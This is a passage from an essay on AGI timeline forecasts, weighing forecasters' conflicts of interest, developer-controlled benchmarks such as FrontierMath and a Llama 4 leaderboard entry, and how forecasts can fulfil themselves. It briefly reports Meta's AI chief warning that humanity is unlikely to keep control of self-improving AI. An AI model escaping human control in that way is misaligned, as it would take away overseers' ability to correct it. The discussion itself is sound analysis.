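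There is some evidence on the other side. When AI Impacts reexamined the collection that Armstrong and Sotala had used, it found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Self-interest could explain this, but selection could explain it just as easily, because someone who thinks AGI is a century off is unlikely to spend a career on it. If selection is the cause, disclosing shareholdings would not fix the problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles, so their errors may well be correlated. Kokotajlo, for example, is a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

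Some forecasters who don't run AI companies also have a financial stake in the question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, now runs a hedge fund. He suggested in a letter to his investors that robots could be mining gold from asteroids by the early 2030s. He gains if others come to share his view but, unlike most forecasters, he also loses money if he's wrong.

Defenders of the executives reply that insiders see systems the public hasn't seen. This is true and sometimes matters. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and METR found a larger speedup inside Anthropic than well-informed outsiders had expected. But companies now release new models every couple of months, so the head start is probably short. It might justify a date a few months earlier than an outsider's, but it can't explain a gap of ten years. Amodei's forecast about code was also wrong, even though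 he had as good a view of that work as anyone.

Their other reply is that people who only wanted to raise money wouldn't ask for the work to slow down. Amodei has done so, and Altman talked about the need to slow frontier research in his September interview with TIME. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was coming soon and that humanity was unlikely to keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also criticised a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry that portrays superintelligence as inevitable, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

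These calls for restraint are good evidence that the executives believe their short timelines, because a real slowdown would cost their companies a great deal, but they aren't evidence that the timelines are right. They also don't entirely rule out self-interest. A slowdown that binds every company protects the leader and gives the others time to catch up, and a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control is also a claim about how powerful it is.

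### Who makes the measurements

A conflict of interest does more harm when it affects the evidence. Sarma and colleagues give two cases. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation and entered it on a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the model Meta released. Outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

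Readers can discount an executive's opinion, but a compromised benchmark also affects the forecasts of people who have no stake. Sarma and colleagues therefore want evaluation to be done outside the leading laboratories, and they want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They add that a single team usually produces each influential forecasting model and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. Independence is hard to achieve in practice, and even their own report was drafted by language models from three companies with a stake in the question.

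### When a forecast changes what happens

Forecasts can also influence what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry built its technology plans around it, and Gordon Moore said that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate. A widely shared belief that AGI will come in 2028 could similarly make that date more likely by attracting money and talented people.

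The effect of money alone is probably modest. Suppose that the computing power available for AI triples every year, and that a wave of short forecasts persuades investors to pay for half as much again. Developers then reach any given level of computing power earlier by

log(1.5)/log(3) ≈ 0.37 years

or about four and a half months. To bring AGI forward by several years, the forecasts would have to raise the rate of growth and keep it raised.

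An alarming forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If those who expect AGI in 2027 persuade governments to halt the largest training runs for a year, AGI will probably arrive later than they predicted, and their critics will count the forecast as another failure.
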